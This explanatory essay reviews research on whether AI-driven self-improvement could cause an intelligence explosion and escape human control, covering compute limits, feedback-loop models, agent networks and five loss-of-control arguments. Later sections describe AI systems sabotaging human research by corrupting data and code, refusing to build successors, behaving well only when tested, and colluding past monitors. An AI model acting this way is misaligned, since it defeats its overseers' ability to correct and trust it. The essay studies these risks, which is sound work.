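A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, better ideas and more careful design can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, they help only up to a point. For example, if it were 0.5 and thinking and compute started out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double total research effort without more compute.

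In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute at various times from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their response implies an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking and compute look like good substitutes.

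But frontier models also grew, so a trial run at nearly full size used more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the new estimate gave an elasticity of −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion would then be possible only if each advance made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

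The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute went on research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed. The case for substitution is also weaker than it looks, because the headline figure of 2.58 falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

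Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many trials. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. The 22 researchers consider such progress plausible but acknowledge that small runs may reveal little about what works at the frontier. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out limits on experimental and training compute.

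### Whether better algorithms need larger training runs

A shortage of compute could also make discoveries less valuable, if their benefits grow with the size of the training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the estimate that efficiency triples every year, found that such improvements had played a negligible part in past gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models to test this and reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

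They wanted to find the source of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its modern features one at a time. They also compared it with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

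Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating their figures to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for a factor of 1,309, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. For very small training runs, the total could be only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the gain from better hardware.

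If this is right, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress because companies would get less out of new algorithms and find it harder to recognise the good ones. A method that greatly improves large training runs may show little benefit in a small trial. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would face both problems.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and the result for 2023 comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond that size. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. As Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers may have favoured methods for large runs because they expected more compute. Under a freeze, companies could still do the very large training runs they can afford now, so they would keep the gains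 already made at that scale, but they might lose the further gains that came from moving to a larger one.

### Data and harder ideas

Even with enough chips, the loop could run short of training data. The 22 researchers expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that surpass them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Some of that progress, such as better filtering of internet text, seems to be a gain companies can make only once.

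Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers supplies some of the missing data. It suits AI research unusually well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow or expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an acceleration to fields where answers are easy to check than to stop it. Some work also suggests that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, which would ease the shortage.

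The remaining objection is that ideas get harder to find, so agents may quickly use up the easy improvements and then gain little from further searching. But Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research in three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 for full automation. The 22 researchers calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if these returns lasted and nothing else slowed it.

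The calculation depends mostly on that condition. It assumes that a larger AI workforce produces proportionately more research effort, but if AI labour can't replace experiments, the workforce could grow a thousandfold with little effect. The dispute over experimental compute therefore matters more than the others to whether software alone could cause an explosion. A bottleneck in experimental compute would still allow a large one-off speed-up before it limited progress.

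### What a short run of measurements can show

Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the index would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never become infinite. Ord points out that a rising growth rate always leads to infinity in the simple growth equation, but that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Whether actual growth is heading for infinity depends on its entire future course and on how far the generation time can fall, and a few months of measurements can't establish either. Whatever the current rate, growth could speed up after a breakthrough or soon hit a ceiling.

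The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. METR's time horizon, a common measure, is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord notes that it could become infinite as soon as a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if the system still couldn't learn efficiently or think creatively. Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a single series of increasingly large models improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a standard transformer. An elasticity calculated from such figures could therefore be above or below 1, depending on the baseline.

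Self-amplification could also begin without any visible change, because in Burtsev's model nothing jumps when the reproduction number passes 1. At the starting pace of research in his scenarios, with a delay of six months, a reproduction number of 1.05 would make an extra improvement grow by only about 0.4% a year. At ten times that pace, it would grow by about 3% a year. Both figures follow from his formula, and both are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in benchmark scores. By the time the acceleration was obvious, the process could have been above the threshold for years. A company that spent more on chips and staff could produce much faster improvement even with a reproduction number below 1.

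Benchmark curves alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Burtsev proposes measuring, over several development cycles, how much each advance adds to later research, how much of that gain survives, and how quickly research gets harder. Ord proposes that companies also report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall in those times would itself be a warning, because people would have less time to check each model before the next one arrived.

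## Many systems, firms and supply chains improving one another: the models

AI companies read one another's papers, use the same software, hire one another's staff and sometimes work with the same models. An advance at one company can speed up research at its rivals, and some of the benefit may come back to it later. Mikhail Burtsev shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a group of developers can amplify one another's gains even if each developer's gains would die away on their own. He measures the strength of a single developer's feedback loop with a reproduction number, which has to exceed 1 for gains to amplify, and uses a table of these numbers for a group.

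### Two laboratories that learn from each other

The table, which Burtsev calls a reproduction matrix, has a row and a column for each developer. Each entry gives how much one unit of improvement at the column's developer improves the row's developer in the next round. The entries on the diagonal, where a developer's row meets its own column, are the developers' own reproduction numbers. The other entries measure transfer from one developer to another. Burtsev divides each transfer by the rate at which the recipient's research is getting harder, so the same discovery helps a developer less if it is running out of easy ideas.

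Suppose that each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 and passes 0.3 to the other. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from Burtsev's paper.) If the laboratories shared nothing, one unit of improvement at laboratory A would lead to 0.8 units in the next round, then 0.64, then 0.51, and would fade away. With sharing, the same unit grows:

| Round | Improvement at A | Improvement at B | Total |
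|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |

In round 2, A keeps 0.64 from its own earlier gain and gets 0.09 back from B. The total rises by 10% every round. This growth factor, 1.1, is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. It is the factor by which improvement across the whole network grows each round once each developer's share has settled. Burtsev uses it as the network's reproduction number. He proves that in networks where improvements pass on without delay, gains amplify when this number is above 1, even if every developer's own number is below 1.

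The exchange has to run both ways. If A passed 0.3 to B and got nothing back, the total would rise from 1.10 to 1.12, fall to 1.09 and then shrink towards zero, because the dominant eigenvalue would be only 0.8. The pair would also stay just below the threshold if one laboratory passed on 0.6 and received 0.05. With five laboratories at the same 0.8, each would need to pass only slightly more than 0.05 to each of the others to cross the threshold.

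Burtsev may overstate the effect of sharing, because in his equations, research gets harder for a developer only as its own capability rises. If several laboratories are looking for the same ideas, a discovery by one also leaves fewer for the others to find.

### Closed laboratories, open exchange and rival blocs

Burtsev simulates three networks to see how their structure might matter, using the same milestones for AGI and ASI as in his single-developer scenarios. Research effort is relative to those scenarios, and the delay is the time before an improvement leads to better research.

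| Network | Developers' own reproduction numbers at the start | Transfer | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 for the leader, below 1 for two others | weak | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | below 1 for all three | strong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | below 1 for every bloc | uneven | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

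The rival blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first. The open network puts in the least, yet it gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed laboratories take. This doesn't prove that openness is more dangerous, because effort, delay and transfer all differ between the networks, and Burtsev chose every value for illustration. No one has measured the transfer terms. To do so, researchers would have to find out how much an advance at one company raises research productivity at another, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

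The point about thresholds holds without such measurements. Extra spending alone doesn't change whether gains amplify, so investment totals don't show how close a network is to the threshold. A regulator can't find out by examining one company at a time either, because every company could truthfully report that its own loop was too weak to sustain itself even if the industry as a whole had crossed the threshold.

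### Chips, money and data

Improvements also pass between industries. AI that writes better software can help engineers design chips and run the factories that make them, and better chips give AI researchers more computing power. Revenue from better AI products pays for more chips and data.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In this model, ideas become harder to find, but automation can offset this because discoveries in one field help research in others and because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

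In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and his co-authors automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5%. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when it might happen. The economists also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but this leaves open whether it will.

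Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to AI companies. The mathematics resembles Burtsev's, but the rows and columns of the matrix stand for things that accumulate (algorithms, data, and compute for training, experiments and inference) instead of laboratories. When the dominant eigenvalue is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. They show that this happens when three loops add up to more than 1:

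software loop + training loop + research loop > 1

- The software loop is the familiar one, in which better algorithms produce better models, which find better algorithms.
- In the training loop, better models earn more money, which buys training compute and data, which make the next models better. Its strength is the percentage rise in income from a 1% gain in capability, multiplied by the combined response of capability to training compute and data.
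- In the research loop, the extra income buys compute for experiments and AI assistants. These improve the algorithms, which in turn improve the models.

Income can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. The formula assumes that the stocks of compute and data eventually grow in proportion to income. The training loop doesn't depend on better algorithms, so a strong enough flow of money into training could sustain acceleration without them.

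Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this sum, because researchers have yet to measure most of the new elasticities, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They estimate the software loop at a little under 0.6, so the other two loops would have to add about 0.4 to bring the sum to 1. They put the response of capability to training compute at 6.5, so training compute alone would add enough if each extra ECI point brought in about 6% more money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 ECI points. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each point brought in at least 7% more, just enough to pass the threshold.

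But if staff output is only about a third of research effort, the software loop falls to roughly 0.2, and each point would need to bring in about 12% more money. Revenue growth is probably lower than that. Adding data and the research loop would lower both requirements by an unknown amount. The wider loops could therefore be decisive, but we can't tell from the available numbers whether they are.

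Revenue is also a poor guide to what AI companies can spend, since investors supply most of the money. The loop therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than the technology. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the boom can't last because leading AI companies can't recover their rising costs, a price war is building, and the productivity gains from AI will disappoint. If he is right, purchases of new chips would fall, but the software loop could continue on the machines companies already had, with less compute than planned.

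The loop through the whole economy looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Economists disagree about what will follow. The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, quotes Daron Acemoglu's view that very large gains for the economy are hard to derive from the tasks AI is meant to perform, and also quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees potential for massive productivity gains. An AI company's own loop can continue before this is settled, because the company can buy more chips as soon as its revenue or funding grows.

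### Loops that wait for construction

The formula shows whether gains amplify but not how quickly. Suppose a software loop multiplies a gain by 1.1 every six months, while an investment loop doubles it every five years. The investment loop amplifies the gain more per round, but after five years the gain has grown 2.6-fold through the software loop and only twofold through the investment loop.

Software loops take months. Burtsev assumes half a year between an improvement in AI and its effect on research, roughly the time needed to train and deploy a new model. Hardware loops take years, because engineers have to design a chip, a factory has to produce it, and someone has to build a data centre to house it. The data centre also needs electricity, cooling and network connections, so a company with enough money and chips may still have to wait for a power station or a grid connection. The slowest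 loop, through the machines that make the chips, could take decades. Cunningham and colleagues focus their estimates on the software loop partly because the economic loops are slower.

Burtsev also simulates a shortage of infrastructure, assuming that ASI would need a hundred times as much compute as AGI and that supply grows by about 28% a year. If supply is already eight times what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI level, infrastructure never delays progress. If supply is only twice what AGI needs, the shortage begins between AGI and ASI, because the remaining fiftyfold growth would take nearly 16 years and the software for ASI would be ready in about 12. If supply is only three quarters of what AGI needs, both AGI and ASI are delayed.

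The assumed growth rate makes a large difference. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently, it would increase fiftyfold in a little over three years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on power, capital or economic growth could slow the expansion.

Such a shortage limits which capabilities companies can deploy, but in Burtsev's simulation it doesn't weaken the feedback at a given level of capability. In practice it might weaken the feedback if research and deployment competed for the same scarce machines.

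### General ability without a general machine

Good's intelligence explosion began with a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, started instead from the separate tasks that make up AI development, such as designing a network, preparing data and testing the result. Specialised systems could take over these tasks one by one. AI technology would then improve recursively, but no individual system would have to rewrite itself or have any aim beyond its own task. A translation system could surpass every human translator, for example, while other systems designed and trained its replacement.

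Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. One of these services would develop new ones, which would make the collection general. If someone needed a task done that no existing system could perform, the development service would produce a system that could. Drexler told EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, that agents would be useful products of this technology rather than its centre. He doesn't deny that people could build a powerful self-modifying agent, but he expects it to arrive in a world that already has superintelligent services, where it would have lost most of its value as a tool.

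Drexler's picture only partly fits today's AI development. Companies do improve AI through a whole research operation, much as he expected. But they rely on broad models that can write code, translate and plan, and they sell agents as a central product. Some customers also want agents that a collection of bounded services would not provide, such as one that will earn them money by any available route with almost no supervision.

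*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a later version of the idea, in which AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable. In the paper's example, several agents produce a financial report. One searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses the trends. A coordinating agent divides up the work and assembles the report. The group can do a job that none of its members could do alone. With enough members and a wide enough range of skills, it might be able to do almost any job.

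Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect costs to push development towards networks of specialised agents. A frontier model is needlessly expensive for most tasks, so businesses have reason to buy cheaper specialists. Scaffolds, the programs that guide agents through their work, add to the specialisation because a scaffold that suits one kind of work often makes an agent worse at others. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, then let agents find and use one another's skills. The network stays sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it becomes almost free, the network's abilities could grow faster than its safeguards. A better program for dividing up tasks could even increase those abilities suddenly, without any improvement in the agents themselves.

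Part of this case has weakened since late 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026, METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more. The more a single model can do, the less it needs a patchwork to make up for its gaps. The argument from cost still holds, because even a model that can do everything may be a wasteful choice for simple work.

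The patchwork might include people too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that hires human experts for narrow tasks or physical work while it sets the objectives and coordinates the whole. Many people could then work throughout the system without anyone directing it.

### Whether a network is easier to control

Drexler thinks dividing AI development among separate systems helps people stay in charge. When these systems design, train and test one another's products, people can inspect what passes between them, which they can't do if all the improvement happens inside one opaque agent. People can also limit the information and resources each system receives. He argues that they can guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, so oversight need not slow basic research. Systems that act on the world would need more care. Developers could also set systems to compete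 and criticise one another's work, and Drexler considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt.

Burtsev's matrix suggests another advantage, which is that amplification between laboratories could be ended without either one stopping its own research. In the example of the two laboratories, reducing the transfer from 0.3 to below 0.2 would be enough. A single laboratory with a reproduction number above 1 has no such transfer to reduce. But if companies stopped publishing to reduce the transfer, their work would also be harder for outsiders to check.

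The strongest reason for pessimism is that a company can test its own model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network, which may form from many companies' products with no clear starting point. If the network then causes harm, responsibility is spread over so many developers and users that it may be impossible to assign. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes rules and monitoring for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its monitors would check individual agents and unusual exchanges between pairs of them, but would not detect a larger group that was developing general abilities together.

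Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for such groups directly. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that teams of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also search records of which agents communicate with each other for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. No one knows what level of these signals would indicate general intelligence. If the change is continuous, there may be no such level, and monitors would have to judge a trend.

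The value of mutual checks depends on how different the systems are. Tomašev and colleagues point out that many agents may be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to work together. This similarity could undermine Drexler's safeguard, because a copy may share the faults it is supposed to catch and may collude more easily. Drexler himself warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he called for more research into how to prevent a collection of services from starting to act like an agent.

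*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily transactions cross their boundaries. On the current course, the paper expects an economy that nobody designed and that has no effective boundary, which means agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. It proposes starting instead with markets insulated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, where people check outputs before they affect the world outside. Most of what agents can earn comes from dealing with that outside world, so every profitable use is a reason to open the boundary further.

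## Why such a course might escape human control: the arguments tested

An argument that AI could escape human control has to show why people could no longer correct, halt or redirect its development. Fast progress alone isn't enough to show this, and neither is a network that nobody designed. Five arguments for a loss of control recur in the literature, based on speed, inherited flaws, dependence, competition and the theory of computation. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, links people's main worries to the pace they expect. Those who expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months worry most about a sudden loss of control or a concentration of power, while those who expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years worry most that humans will lose their influence bit by bit. The arguments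 from speed and inherited flaws matter most to the first group, and those from dependence and competition to the second. The argument from the theory of computation would apply at any pace.

### Speed

1. Checking a new AI system takes a fixed amount of time.
2. As AI takes over AI research, systems improve more during that time.
3. People therefore make decisions about systems that differ more and more from the ones they have checked.

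Suppose a thorough review takes three months. If capability doubles every year, the newest system at the end of the review is 1.19 times as capable as the one reviewed. If capability doubles every month, it is 8 times as capable.

A convenient unit for these ratios is the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. According to 80,000 Hours, that number has more than tripled every year for the past five years. In March 2025 Tom Davidson estimated that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and might fit as many as ten. At the past rate, the ratio after a three-month review would be about 1.3. It would be 2.3 if three years of progress happened in one year, and about 16 if ten did. Monthly doubling is therefore within the range Davidson thought possible, but well above his best guess.

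AI can also speed up oversight, because it can read code, run tests and search records around the clock. To bring the ratio back to 1.19 under monthly doubling, it would have to cut the review from three months to about a week. But some of the work may not speed up. Suppose half of the three months goes on testing, which AI makes ten times faster, and half on people discussing the results and watching how the system behaves in use. The review would still take about seven weeks, and the ratio would be 3.1. Even instant testing would only lower it to 2.8. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond.

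The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that developers move on before the review is finished. A company that waits for the result never uses an unchecked system, however fast its research could go. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. If review time is fixed, companies give up more progress for each month they wait as research gets faster. Whether they would wait depends largely on their competitors.

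### Inherited flaws

1. AI systems increasingly train, test and correct their successors.
2. A flawed system can pass its flaws on to the systems it helps to build.
3. Flaws therefore accumulate until people can't trust any system, including those they use for checking.

Experiments have shown that some traits pass from one model to another. How fast flaws would build up depends on how often new ones appear and how often someone removes them. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault into a line of systems, and nobody repairs the faults. After 50 generations, about 61% of lines would still be sound (0.99^50). Fifty generations would take 25 years if a new one appeared every six months, but about four years if one appeared every month.

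Now suppose that half of the faulty lines are repaired in each generation. The share of faulty lines stops growing once repairs match new faults, and about 98% of lines stay sound however many generations pass. In general, the share of sound lines settles at

repair rate / (repair rate + fault rate)

With a repair rate of 10%, it would settle at 91%. With a repair rate of 1%, it would fall towards 50%, though it would still be 68% after 50 generations.

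The argument therefore depends on repair, and the reassuring calculation is weak because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to fix. Unwanted aims may be harder to detect than mistakes in arithmetic, because a system that has them might behave well whenever someone tests it. If just one new fault in ten were impossible to repair, 5% of lines would carry such a fault after 50 generations and 39% after 500. A system that deliberately corrupted its successors, as Ord fears, would be worse because it would work against the repairs. Nobody has measured either rate for serious misalignment. The lines may also not be independent, since many companies could build on the same faulty model.

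More capable systems might repair themselves, but this helps only if they and their developers agree on what counts as a fault. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI systems would probably improve themselves if they could. But it argues that they wouldn't necessarily change in ways people would like, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder. A system might well fix a bug that got in the way of its aims, but it wouldn't have the same reason to change the aims themselves.

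### Why a misaligned system might not build a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, uses this reasoning to challenge the argument from inheritance. Salib argues that if people should fear a more capable system with different aims, so should an AI system about to build one. Words such as "fear" can be taken as metaphors, Salib says, since the argument requires only that systems plan and act in pursuit of goals.

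An AI system may fail to pass its goal on to its successor, because training rewards a system for results and the system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied those results. Salib imagines a system that is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. It trains a better system with the same rewards, but the new system finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. Although the new system makes more paper clips, it is a dangerous failure by the first system's standards.

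This kind of mistake occurs in real systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the agent in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

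A system that changed itself instead of building a separate successor would still face the risk. Salib doubts that it could stop just before its values changed unless it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them. Exact copies would share its aims, but if its aim was to bend metal itself, each copy would be a competitor. Running on faster hardware is safer, though Salib thinks even this could change a system's priorities. The system might also have to build a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

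Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own aims. In three of the six possible orders, it can align a successor before it recognises the danger, so it never has a reason to stop. In the other three, it pauses at some point until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is that the system first recognises the danger, then becomes able to improve itself, and only later solves alignment. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon as well.

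Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", but acknowledges that companies could keep improving AI anyway. Anthropic already assigns Claude experiments to run for its research. Salib's argument also excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, which could pass on accidental flaws without facing the dilemma. Selection may also favour systems that don't care whether their successors share their aims, because they would go ahead while more cautious ones held back.

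Even if AI systems did resist, people might not be in control. Salib suggests that a few capable systems could stop humans from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and damaging hardware. That might prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would have lost the power to direct AI research. The objection is strongest against the scenario in which a scheming system freely chooses to improve itself as far as possible, and it does little to rule out flaws that spread because companies keep ordering new models.

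### Dependence

1. People and organisations hand essential work to AI because it is cheaper or better.
2. The staff, skills and older systems that could take over again disappear.
3. Switching AI off would then do more harm than people are willing to accept, so they can no longer halt it in practice.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence economies, states and cultures partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need their work. In the US, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

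If AI did most of the work, these incentives would weaken. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. None of this requires a sudden jump in capability or AI systems that seek power. People might get richer while their influence shrank, which would make the change easy to miss. In the extreme case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford basic necessities.

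Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this loss of human participation rather than on the disruption that switching AI off would cause. But they describe a mechanism that would increase that disruption. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. Skills could therefore start to disappear before AI could replace them. Companies that kept close human oversight would also risk losing business to companies that didn't.

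*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that the damage could build unevenly, with small disruptions weakening a society's resilience until a single critical event sets off a catastrophe. Because no single system causes this, much of the response would have to come after developers release their models, through managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

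Dependence alone isn't a loss of control, since societies depend on electricity and still regulate it. They could require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep trained staff and practise working without AI, and a rule that applied to every competitor wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies that had grown rich from AI would have the means to weaken such rules, and that no earlier technology could replace human thinking so broadly. That is a good reason to expect pressure on governments, but it doesn't show that governments would always give in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Failures, public anger or new laws could interrupt that progress.

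The third premise also conflates shutting down existing AI systems with stopping the development of more capable ones. Shutting down the systems that a hospital uses could endanger patients, but a ban on training more capable models would leave those systems running. Dependence on existing AI therefore doesn't prevent people from stopping further development. A freeze on development would become hard to accept, however, if the economy came to rely on continual improvement, for instance because investors had paid for data centres that only better models could make profitable, or because defending against new cyberattacks required ever better AI.

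### No one in charge

1. Competition rewards organisations that hand decisions to faster AI systems.
2. If one organisation holds back, another takes its place.
3. The process can therefore continue even if none of those involved wants the result.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one of its stories, companies adopt software to help managers make decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade with one another faster than people can follow, and they stop using banks because banks are too slow. Critch calls the result a "production web". Goods become so cheap that nobody can convince a court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time people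 agree that something is wrong, they rely on the companies for their basic needs. The companies keep producing until they use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

In Critch's second version, companies automate engineering before management, and in the third, the banks automate and keep up. Both end the same way, because the competition to produce more doesn't depend on any particular participant. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if different people take the lead or someone stops to look in a shop window and then catches up. Likewise, fixing or shutting down a single AI system or company would not be enough to change the outcome. In the third version, some people ask their governments to shut down the whole web of companies, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

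The story is least convincing near the end. An AI manager that faithfully served its company's owners would presumably not let them run out of water. It could warn the board and try to reach an agreement with other companies. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque sets of parameters trained for productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. In that case, flawed systems cause the catastrophe, and competition only makes it harder to stop.

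But AI systems that faithfully follow instructions could also take part in the early stages. A board might tell its AI manager to consult the board less often because consultation slows the company down. The manager would be following instructions, even though each such order reduced the board's influence. Every board might wish that all companies would slow down, but none would want to go first.

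Whether two companies could agree to pause depends on what each would gain by racing while the other pauses. Suppose each company gets 3 points if both pause and 2 if both race, and a company that pauses while the other races gets 1. If racing alone brings 4 points, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither company can rely on the other's promise to pause unless someone can enforce it. Now suppose that racing alone brings only 2.5 points, because the winner would also have to live with a dangerous system. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause.

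Salib suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, which is somewhat easier to solve. Companies would still need good evidence that their rivals had paused, but they wouldn't need punishments harsh enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. Much depends on how dangerous companies think the technology is, because one that sees little danger will value racing alone much more highly. Critch also cites research showing that competition doesn't always lower safety standards, which in some industries have converged on a middle level or risen. The argument therefore identifies a real obstacle to control, but not necessarily an insurmountable one.

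### Limits in principle

1. No program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Containing a superintelligent system would require such a program.
3. Nobody can therefore guarantee its containment.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out to prove the claim in their title. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

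No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will cause harm. Suppose one could. Take any program T and build a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. Since this would work for any T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

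Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Their strict definition of containment requires the control system to block the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it run otherwise.

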